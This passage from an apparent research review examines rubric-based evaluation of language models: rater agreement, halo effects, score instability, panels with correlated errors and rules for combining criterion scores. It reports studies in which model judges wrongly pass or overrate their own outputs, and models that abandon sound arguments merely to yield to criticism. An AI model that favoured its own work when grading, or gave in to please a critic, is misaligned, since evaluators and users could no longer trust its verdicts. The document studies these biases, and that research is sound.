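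Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so an evaluator can't divide changes of position in this way. Henselmans and colleagues propose giving the model a role and a responsibility in a realistic situation, along with someone affected by the decision who could accept or reject a concession. In the intensive-care example, a relative of the older patient might point out that the younger one can be treated safely on an ordinary ward. A model that then changed its recommendation would be responding to a relevant fact. But a person's acceptance doesn't prove that a concession was justified, since people also accept concessions that merely please them.

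Expert ratings of critiques could provide another standard. On Cooper and colleagues' scale, a critique whose centrality and strength multiply to 0.25 should reduce a believer's confidence in the position by a quarter. An evaluator could record a model's confidence before and after it reads each critique, and check whether strong critiques change that confidence more than weak ones. A model that drops the Aunt Dahlia argument after reading that premise 2 is a moral claim has a good reason to do so, but if it also drops the argument when told that premise 1 contains an "ought", it is probably just yielding to criticism.

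## How reliably people and models apply a rubric

Two raters can score the same response differently on the same criterion. Before relying on rubric scores, an evaluator should check whether raters agree, whether they judge each criterion separately, and whether they give the same response the same score a second time.

### Do raters agree?

Experts who grade without a rubric often disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script using a model solution but no points scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script were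 6.47 points apart on average.

According to Nagl, rubrics improve agreement, especially if they are specific to the task and raters also get training or see example answers. Raters still differ in strictness and in how they read the criteria. Exam boards therefore have graders practise on the same scripts, mix in scripts with known scores, and have two people grade each answer.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on yes-or-no criteria for legal and financial questions. Two experts and three model judges marked GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to 101 tasks.

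| Judge | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

If raters mark half the criteria as met, a kappa of 0.60 means they agree on 80% of all the criteria and disagree on about three of the 16 or 17 in a typical PRBench rubric. There was much less disagreement about the rubrics themselves, as independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

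Two of the models matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other. If the experts make random mistakes, a judge that made none would match them better, because only one side of the comparison would contain mistakes. If those mistakes are independent and half the criteria are met, the judge's kappa with each expert would be √0.589, or about 0.77. The two models were therefore about as reliable as one expert, and could still make many mistakes.

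Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, obtained a similar result with 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine. Replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. But they tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, so the best combination may have done well partly by chance.

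*OmniVCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) also reported agreement on overall scores. The benchmark consists of questions about figures from cell biology papers. A DeepSeek model scores each response from 1 to 5 on several dimensions and then overall. Across 884 responses, its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.877 with the average of three cell biologists' scores. For the questions that ask for a hypothesis, the correlation was 0.709, and agreement on the individual dimensions was lower than on the overall score.

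This is compatible with the PRBench result. Models and experts can be equally unreliable on a single criterion, while a total that combines several criteria is more reliable because random errors partly cancel out. If two raters' scores for one criterion have a correlation of r, and n such criteria measure the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between the raters' totals is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

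With r = 0.5 and four criteria, the reliability of the total is 0.8. Totals also hide disagreements about where a fault belongs. For the hospital question, one rater might deduct a point from model B's explanation and another from its argument, and both would report the same total. A rubric can therefore rank models reliably even when its separate scores are too unreliable to show what is wrong with one response.

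It is also easier to agree on total scores when the responses differ widely in quality. Li and colleagues used responses from one strong model and two much weaker ones. Within each model's responses, the correlation between the judge's scores and the biologists' scores ranged from 0.778 to 0.865.

Agreement can improve if the rubric fits the question better. The original rubric for hypotheses rewarded weighing rival explanations, which the questions did not always ask for. In a pilot with 24 questions, Li and colleagues tried a version that scored whether a hypothesis fitted the observations, was plausible and could be tested. Weighted kappa between two further annotators rose from 0.46 to 0.77. It is unclear whether these annotators were people, because the paper describes them as biologists but also gives a temperature setting for their scoring, which makes sense only for a language model.

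How well models apply a rubric also depends on the kind of text they score. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, apply human rubrics. The models' scores correlated with human scores at roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and assistant replies, about 0.5 for news summaries and less than 0.3 for biomedical summaries. The models judged fluency and engagement much better than factual accuracy.

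### The halo effect

Because of the halo effect, a teacher who admires an essay's argument may also give it a generous mark for grammar. Researchers look for this effect in the correlations between criteria. Factor analysis tries to explain these correlations with a small number of underlying factors. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the single combination of criteria that accounts for the most variation. If every pair of k criteria has a correlation of r, its share of the variation is

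(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For five criteria, this is 36% when r is 0.2 and 84% when r is 0.8. In the second case, the five criteria measure nearly the same thing.

However, a large share doesn't prove there is a halo, because good writers tend to do well on several criteria. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently scores rise and fall together, can also mislead. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that errors which occur together can raise alpha, so the judge with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate. It recommends comparing verdicts with correct labels and reporting how often the judge wrongly passes or fails a response on each criterion.

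In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate halo from real differences in quality. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five skills. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the criterion. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, an overall impression may be affecting both scores. The correlations between these unexplained parts of the scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

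Whether models have a stronger halo effect than people is still unclear. Sunkavalli's first comparison used human scores from a different exam and suggested that models might have the stronger effect. When models and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, people showed the stronger effect. On one set of essays, the typical model had a correlation of 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. But the human figures depended heavily on the method of calculation, and were close to zero for this set when the statistical model included only the human raters.

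Scoring each skill in a separate call reduced the halo effect. Across six of the cheaper models, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six showed a reduction. This test was exploratory, and a smaller halo effect does not necessarily mean more accurate scores.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the accuracy of three fast models in September 2026. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels when the judge saw one criterion per call. The figure in brackets is the change, in percentage points, when the judge saw the whole rubric in one call.

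| Dataset | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 77.8 (−0.9) | 76.1 (+0.7) | 79.0 (+2.2) |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 70.4 (+0.5) | 79.6 (+0.5) | 76.2 (+0.2) |
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 14.1 (+5.9) | 29.8 (+6.1) | 15.0 (−1.5) |
| FED-Turn (single chat replies) | 62.5 (+3.0) | 65.2 (+0.5) | 63.8 (−1.3) |
| FED-Dialogue (whole chats) | 51.5 (0.0) | 60.5 (−2.6) | 50.0 (+3.0) |
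| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 39.2 (0.0) | 54.6 (−4.5) | 46.8 (+2.5) |
| LFQA (long answers) | 71.6 (−5.3) | 67.6 (−1.4) | 65.2 (+2.6) |
| USR-TC (chats about a topic) | 68.3 (−1.1) | 70.7 (0.0) | 68.4 (+1.5) |
| USR-PC (chats in character) | 74.0 (−2.7) | 74.3 (−2.3) | 69.7 (−0.3) |

Neither method was more accurate overall. Allowing for the number of comparisons, only Luna's and Gemini's gains on ELLIPSE, and perhaps Luna's loss on LFQA, were clearly larger than chance would produce. Without ELLIPSE, the average changes were −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, all within the margin of error.

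The model judges were unusually strict on ELLIPSE. Human raters put 36.3% of scores in the top two levels, but none of the three models put more than 4.2% there when marking one criterion at a time. Reading the whole rubric made Luna and Gemini somewhat less strict. Rounding also partly explains the low accuracy, since nearly half the human averages lay midway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

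Accuracy is a poor test for halo when human scores for different criteria are also correlated. In HelpSteer2, human scores for correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. A judge that gave every criterion the same score as its general impression could still do well on such data. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, so an evaluator who only wants a total may prefer the whole-rubric method. Separate calls are easier to justify when someone will use the individual scores to diagnose faults.

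### Scoring the same output again

When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a sample of the whole-rubric requests, 13.8% of Luna's verdicts changed. So did 7.4% of Gemini's and 12.1% of DeepSeek's, even though both models ran at a temperature of zero. Pairwise verdicts can also be unstable.

The order of the criteria is another possible cause of change. When a judge marks a whole rubric in one call, its first verdict may influence the next, as earlier scores left in a prompt are known to do. Marking each criterion in a separate call prevents this. Switching between the two methods changed a larger share of verdicts than repeating the same request did, by about 10 percentage points for Luna and DeepSeek and 3.5 points for Gemini. Order could account for only part of this difference, because switching also changes the length of the prompt and the opportunity for a halo effect. An evaluator can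 measure the effect of order directly by marking a sample again with the criteria reversed.

Averaging repeated scores makes them more stable, though nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges reached a reliability of at least 0.80 with a single score, and the other three reached it with two. But averaging does not correct a consistent mistake. On three of four English essay sets, even the best judge's average of three scores differed more from the human scores than two trained raters' scores differed from each other.

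Repeating an identical prompt also doesn't test the effect of its wording. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient changed little in Portuguese but considerably in English. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) raises the possibility that a rubric's wording alone contains clues to the verdict.

Replacing a judge with a newer version can cause much larger shifts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A school that switched versions from one year to the next might conclude that its students' writing had declined. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time. Calibrating each version against 100 human-scored essays reduced the apparent decline from 133 points to 0.1 on average.

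### Strict and lenient judges

The 12 models differed mainly in strictness. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below. Their correlations with the human scores, which do not reflect strictness, were all between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between two trained people.

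With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the Brazilian essays passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. The remedy is to have people score some of the essays, calculate the model's average error on them, and subtract it from all the model's scores. With 100 essays scored by people, wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed.

Across all 12 judges, this correction reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Ten essays were enough to bring it down to 167. The remaining error comes from judges and people disagreeing about particular essays. On two of the four English essay sets, the models were also stricter with strong essays than with weak ones, which a single correction can't fix.

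*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small models gave nearly the same scores as expensive ones. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% for the Brazilian essays. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges began to disagree. The rubrics came from exams, and nearly all of their benefit came from the official answers they contained. Comparing a response with an official answer leaves less to the judge's discretion than grading an essay.

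### Judges that favour their own outputs

Judges can also respond to features that the rubric does not mention. Nagl warns that text in an answer can mislead models that grade with rubrics. A model judge may favour responses that it wrote itself.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins, measures this with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". The measure is

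self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. Leniency that raises both rates by the same factor doesn't change the ratio.

On tests of computer code, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. This may be because the few mistakes in GPT-5's own code were harder to spot. When the researchers compared only code that was similarly hard to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups and zero in the easiest. On tests of following simple instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

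HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five models. After the team corrected for general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 5 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 11 points too high. Llama 4 Maverick did not favour itself. Judges were especially likely to favour their own outputs on criteria that carry a penalty.

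Rubrics offer some protection against self-preference, which was much stronger in pairwise comparisons. Judging one criterion at a time, the remedy for the halo effect, made self-preference slightly worse than judging all the criteria at once. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Removing criteria on which judges often disagreed also helped.

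Hiding which model wrote each answer does not stop model judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this effect by only about 8%, and removing the rubric did not weaken it.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no preference for models from the judge's own family, perhaps because its judges could compare responses with an official answer. The code tests also had objective criteria, but judges had to work out what the program would do, which left them more room to excuse a mistake.

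### Faster judges

Most LLM judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which takes time and money. A decision model writes no text and returns a probability for each permitted verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one called Jev on their nine datasets for about six cents in total. The three LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much when they marked one criterion at a time. Jev was significantly more accurate in four of the 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another four.

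In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) describe a judge they developed that turns the response and each level of the rubric into lists of numbers, then picks the level that matches best. It can store and reuse the rubric's numbers, so each judgement takes about 28 milliseconds however long the rubric is. Jev took 211 milliseconds with five levels of 3,000 tokens each.

RubriX was correct in 75.4% of judgements on unfamiliar criteria from the same sources as its training data, compared with 57.1% for Jev. But Jev was more accurate on six of eight sets of human scores. Neither model could reliably rank responses to the same task for the legal answers that Yang and colleagues' attorneys had scored, and the average correlation with the attorneys' scores was close to zero.

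These judges give no reasons, so a person who disputes a verdict has nothing to examine. An evaluator could use one for easy cases and send uncertain ones to an LLM judge. With Jev as the first judge, this combination matched the best LLM judge on seven of the nine datasets for less than half the cost. But it beat the most accurate single judge by at most 2 points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off for "uncertain" with hindsight, because the LLM judges made many of the same mistakes as Jev.

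### Panels that make the same mistakes

Panels of judges are commonly used to reduce the effect of individual errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time.

To see how independent the judges were, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of the seven datasets with graded scales. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their 252 verdicts on these cases. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected rate would have been about 50.3%, after allowing for the judges' general tendency to give the same wrong score for a particular criterion.

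Some of these "mistakes" may be legitimate readings of an ambiguous case. Several people had labelled 72 of the cases, and they disagreed with one another in 62 of them. Still, on the full datasets, the panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of its best member.

Judges from different companies may not be independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures independence by checking how often two models fail the same question. If each model fails an easy question 10% of the time and they are independent, both should fail it 1% of the time. A higher rate suggests that they share a weakness, especially if they also choose the same wrong option.

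Kuai and colleagues found that, among 18 models from six families, judges tended to approve more wrong answers from models whose errors resembled their own, with a correlation of about 0.5. They then gave more weight to accurate judges and less to judges whose errors resembled those of the evaluated model or the other judges. This raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote. Their experiment tested whether judges could recognise correct answers, so the gain may differ when judges apply a rubric.

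## Combining the separate scores into one number

A rubric produces several scores for each output, but a hospital may need to use them to choose a single model. The rule for combining the scores determines how much strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another.

### The main rules, with an example

Suppose two new models, again called A and B, have these average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

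| | Answers | Explanations | Stability | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Each rule below uses the same eight numbers. In the formulas, s is a score, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ | 0.70 | 0.75 |
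| Weighted sum, weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 | the same | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Equal weights, with a penalty of 0.1 because B invented a source | weighted sum − penalties | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Minimum threshold | accept only if stability ≥ 0.6 | accepted | rejected |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄)^(1/4) | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Lowest score | min(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Dominance | at least as good on every score and better on one | does not dominate | does not dominate |

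In a weighted sum, a gain in one quality can make up for a loss in any other at a fixed rate. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out in *Ratings and rankings*, a study of indices such as university league tables, that this rate is the ratio of the two weights. With the second set of weights, stability counts five times as much as explanations, so a gain of 0.1 in stability makes up for a loss of 0.5 in explanations. If the other three qualities share the remaining weight equally, model A wins whenever stability has more than a third of the total weight.

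The order of averaging can also change the weights. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, calculates a weighted score for each task and then averages the tasks equally. If the criteria within each task have equal weights, a criterion in a task with five criteria counts four times as much towards the final score as one in a task with 20.

Penalties are negative weights, so good qualities can still make up for a fault. In the HealthBench rubric for the woman in labour, a response that met every positive criterion but incurred one 10-point penalty would score 65/75, or 0.87. HealthBench allows a single conversation to score below zero, but Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric raises negative scores to 0, so a useless response and a harmful one can get the same score.

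With a minimum threshold, a high score on one quality can't make up for a score below the minimum on another. If the evaluator requires a stability of 0.6, Model B fails despite its better explanations, and Model A would fail if the evaluator required 0.5 for explanations. Thresholds suit qualities that a user can't do without. However, under a threshold of 0.6, a model scoring 0.59 fails and one scoring 0.61 passes, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

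With a geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. Losing 0.1 therefore lowers the result more when a score is already low, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. Cooper and colleagues multiply centrality by strength, which works the same way, so a critique that refutes nothing gets zero however central its target is.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats several of these rules as cases of one formula:

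mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. Lowering p therefore reduces how much high scores can offset low ones. Fourati applied the formula to published scores for GPT-5 in ten areas of ability. The ordinary average was 58%, but the geometric mean was 16%, mainly because the model scored zero for storing long-term memories.

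Strictly, that zero should have made the geometric mean zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. A replacement 10,000 times larger would raise the score from 16% to about 40%. Anyone who multiplies scores therefore needs a good reason for choosing the lowest value on the scale.

Under dominance, a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another. This method needs no weights, but it often produces no winner. If two models are equally good overall and their scores vary independently across criteria, the chance that one beats the other on all n criteria is 2 × 0.5ⁿ, which is 12.5% for four criteria and 0.2% for ten.

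### Why a weight can differ from its influence

Suppose the evaluator splits stability into two criteria, one for repeated questions and one for reworded questions, and each model gets its old stability score on both. With five equal weights, model A now wins by 0.74 to 0.70. Stability now has two-fifths of the weight, although the evaluator never decided that it mattered more.

Two criteria that only partly overlap can still count the same quality twice. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. The three scores have equal variance. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both. To measure each criterion's influence, they square its correlation with the total. This gives 0.66 for teaching and for administration but only 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly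 complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching.

One remedy is to give overlapping criteria less weight, as Shen and colleagues do in the final step of RRD. They estimate the correlations between criteria and choose weights that would count each criterion equally if the correlations were removed. For the dean, this would give publications a weight of 0.40 and teaching and administration 0.30 each. The influence of publications would rise to 0.33 and the influence of teaching and administration would fall to 0.57 each, which reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it.

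Fu and colleagues keep near-duplicate criteria because repetition may signal importance. They add that merging criteria requires another judgement by a model, which could introduce its own biases.

Influence also depends on how much the scores vary. In the example above, answers had 30% of the weight in one scheme but didn't affect the result, because both models scored 1.0 on them. The heavy weight on coherence in RQEval's legal weighting made no difference for a similar reason. Greater variance gives a criterion more influence. If the dean's three criteria are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications have an influence of 0.78 and the others 0.11 each, despite the equal weights.

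The standard remedy is to rescale the criteria so that they vary equally. However, an experiment by Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, suggests that rescaling can make a ranking worse. They looked at judges that score each criterion by how much more probable "yes" is than "no". For each criterion, they calculated the gap between the judge's average score for responses that meet it and its average score for those that don't. They showed that

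effective weight = stated weight × gap

If a judge's scores average 0.9 for responses that meet one criterion and 0.1 for those that don't, the gap is 0.8. If the averages for another criterion are 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is 0.2, so the first criterion counts four times as much.

Fan and colleagues then used the correct labels to make every gap equal. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. They explain that the judge is often uncertain when a gap is small, and that stretching the gap also magnifies the judge's random errors. Capping how much any one criterion could separate two responses worked better. "Right order" here means that a response meeting more criteria ranks higher, so the experiment did not test whether people would agree with the ranking.

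*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) makes the related criticism that equal weights give a doubtful verdict as much influence as a confident one. But giving doubtful verdicts less weight also reduces the influence of criteria that are both important and hard to judge.

### Choosing the weights

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, show how equal weights can give an incorrect response a higher score than a correct one. One response correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another gets the capital wrong but scores higher because it includes a heading and a friendly closing, and so meets more criteria.

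One method has a language model compare the criteria two at a time to determine which matters more for the question. The model compares each pair in both orders, and a difference in importance counts only if the two results agree. The more important criterion should then get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. When the comparisons conflict, the method prompts the model to reconsider them and then finds a compromise set of weights.

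Suppose the rubric contains only the three criteria above, the model ranks correctness above the other two, and the multiple is 3. The weights are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct response wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With a multiple of 2, the responses would tie. A threshold for correctness would rule out the incorrect response without any weights.

Experts' weights can also be questionable. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared the weights in rubrics written by people with the views of a panel, five expert roles played by GPT-5.5, on which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. Some of these cases may be mistakes by the model.

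Aich and colleagues also calculated that a response that failed one essential criterion but met all the others could keep an average of 95% of the score across 60 rubrics. The average is high partly because the rubrics are long, as failing one of 20 equally weighted criteria always leaves 95% of the score. Adding criteria to a rubric therefore reduces the penalty for failing an essential one, unless the writer also adds a threshold.

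On benchmarks, better weights have usually produced small gains. With GPT-4o as the judge, adjusting RRD's equal weights for correlation raised its accuracy on JudgeBench by 3.3 percentage points, or about 12 pairs. Using weights chosen by a language model instead raised it by 2.4 points. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and tried four ways of weighting and grouping them. The best and worst differed by 1.0 percentage point with one judge and 1.9 with another, and no method was best for both. They did not test thresholds or products.

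The verdicts on individual criteria may matter more than how they are combined. In *CriterAlign*'s experiments on code preferences, a basic rubric matched people's preferences 47.5% of the time with equal weights and 49.6% with weights set by a language model. Replacing the sum with a final overall comparison by a language model raised this only to 50.3%. The match rate reached 61.8% when the judge compared the two responses on each criterion, although that version also used RRD's better criteria.

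### Learning the combination from people: LLM-Rubric

If people have given overall scores to some outputs, an evaluator can use regression to find the weights that best reproduce those scores. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for a set of chemistry exams in which the points for each criterion were missing. For three of the four questions, the weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the teaching assistants' scores. The assistants were applying a points scheme, so a weighted sum was bound to fit well, but overall opinions are much harder to predict.

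Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Rubric*, tried to predict how satisfied a particular person would be with a chatbot conversation about computer support. Their method works as follows:

1. People write a rubric. This one had eight questions, on qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and a ninth on overall satisfaction. Answers generally ran from 1 to 4.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers each question in a separate call. The software records the probability of every permitted answer, so a confident 3 differs from a hesitant one.
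3. A small neural network takes all these probabilities and predicts how a given human rater would answer each question.
4. The predicted satisfaction score is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

The network has two sets of weights, one shared by all raters and one for each rater. In its first layer,

output = σ((W + Wₐ) × input)

where W is the shared set, Wₐ is the adjustment for rater a, and σ is a function that lets the network learn more than a weighted sum. The adjustments allow for one rater caring more about citations than another, or rarely giving a 4. Training begins with all nine questions and then concentrates on satisfaction.

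Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 people gave to artificial conversations. They then tested it on 223 real conversations that 13 of the same people had held and rated. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.

| Prediction of satisfaction | Error (scale of 1 to 4) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's own overall score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
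| That score, adjusted for each rater | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| LLM-Rubric without adjustments for each rater | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| LLM-Rubric, also given the rater's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.289 | 0.717 |

The eight extra questions and the adjustments for each rater both helped considerably, but the resulting correlation of 0.350 is still modest. The correlation doubled when the network was given the rater's own answers, so the main obstacle was that the language model scored the separate qualities poorly. Its scores for redundancy had a correlation of only 0.030 with people's.

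The errors and correlations are also hard to reconcile. For the artificial conversations, predicting the average rating every time gives an error of 0.82, while LLM-Rubric's error was 0.396. If both figures and the correlation came from the same pool of ratings, the correlation would have to be at least 0.87, but the paper reports 0.401. The reported correlations may be averages of correlations calculated separately for each rater. In that case, much of the reduction in error would come from learning how generous each rater is, which does not help to rank conversations.

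Most later methods are designed to avoid collecting human ratings for every new rubric. RRD takes its weights from correlations between criteria, and *Not All Criteria Matter* takes them from a language model's comparisons. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) derives weights from the distribution of scores, partly because language models tend to bunch their scores together, which leaves little variation to use. These methods are cheaper, but none can detect that a particular group of users cares more about citations than about brevity.

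### Rubric-Calibrated Preferences

Another approach combines a rubric with comparisons. Comparing responses to the same question can reveal small differences between them, but the resulting Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so scores from separate questions aren't comparable. For example, the best of ten bad responses may score as high as the best of ten good ones. The rubric's yes-or-no criteria provide a common standard, but many responses meet exactly the same ones.

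Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, published in September, use comparisons to set the order and criteria to set the scale. They tested the method on search results:

1. For each search query, a language model reads ten documents at a time and scores their relevance. The software keeps only the differences between these scores and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, which puts the documents in order.
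2. The language model also answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it is on the right topic, whether it directly answers the query and whether it treats the topic in depth.
3. A statistical model shifts and stretches each query's Bradley–Terry scores so that they predict these answers as well as possible.

The third step uses item response theory, which exam boards use to put students who sat different tests on one scale. Here the documents are the students and the criteria are the exam questions:

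P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(τθ + α − β)))

θ is the document's Bradley–Terry score. The numbers τ and α stretch and shift the scores for one query. The other two belong to the criterion and are the same for every query: β is its difficulty, and γ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones.

On one set of queries, the criteria had difficulties of −2.57 for being on topic, 0.71 for answering directly and 4.12 for treating the topic in depth. A document with a calibrated score (τθ + α) of 0.71 therefore has a 50% chance of passing the criterion on direct answers, whatever the query. It has about a 98% chance of passing the one on topic and a 9% chance of passing the one on depth. Because τ is always positive, calibration can't change the order of documents within a query.

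To check the scale, 46 paid annotators graded documents without seeing the system's scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. For individual documents pooled across queries, the correlation rose from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83, depending on the collection.

The rubric provided most of the benefit for comparing search systems. Scoring documents by the share of criteria they passed, without comparisons, distinguished about as many pairs of systems as the full method. The comparisons mainly broke ties. On queries where they had a preference, three other language models preferred the full method's ten best documents to the rubric's at least 80% of the time. People did not repeat this test.

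The annotators' questions resembled the rubric by design, which probably increased the agreement. Both measured whether a document seemed relevant, not whether it was true. Cohere, which funded the research, sells two of the 14 systems compared, although another company's products took the top two places on the main set of queries.

Schmidt and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbot leaderboards, but search relevance is an easier case. Their five criteria for relevance are successively harder tests of roughly one quality, so a single scale fits them well. Answers, explanations, stability and argument are different qualities, and a model can pass a hard test of one while failing an easy test of another. The researchers propose giving each quality its own scale and comparing candidates by dominance, but they have not tested this.

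Some evidence from outside the field of search supports this. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five experts judge the beauty of images by both comparison and rating. Comparisons produced more consistent rankings, while the ratings on which the experts closely agreed provided the common scale.

### Should an evaluator publish a total?

The reasons for combining scores are partly practical. Paruolo and colleagues describe composite indices as a response to the need to rate countries, hospitals or universities. Hashemi and colleagues say that a combined score can be used to monitor a system, demonstrate an improvement or run a competition. Without a published total, many readers would make their own by averaging the columns or looking only at the first one, and nobody could examine the weights they used.

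A total can also be more reliable than its parts. Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges agreed only moderately on individual criteria for AI research reports but ranked the three systems in the same order. However, the order of the top two was statistically clear with only one judge.

Critics object that a total presents a value judgement as a measurement. The scores of models A and B don't show how much stability is worth relative to explanations. Paruolo and colleagues warn that policy-makers may take such numbers at face value, for example by merging universities because a popular league table favours large ones. Fourati objects that an average can make a system look capable even when it completely lacks an essential ability.

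Fitting the total score to human judgements bases the weights on evidence rather than an arbitrary choice, but that evidence shows only what the raters liked. Hashemi and colleagues' method predicts user satisfaction, but they do not recommend it as the goal of chatbot development. A satisfied user may have received false information, and the conversation may have harmed someone else. The researchers also warn that once a score becomes a target, developers may produce texts designed to score well on it.

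The critics' objections apply mainly to a total published alone. If the evaluator also publishes the separate scores and the rule, readers can apply their own weights and see any serious weakness. The evaluator can also report how much the weights could change before the ranking changed. For models A and B, the evaluator would report that B leads 0.75 to 0.70 with equal weights, but that A leads if stability gets more than a third of the weight and the other qualities share the rest equally.

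## Experiments that compare rubrics with preferences and overall ratings

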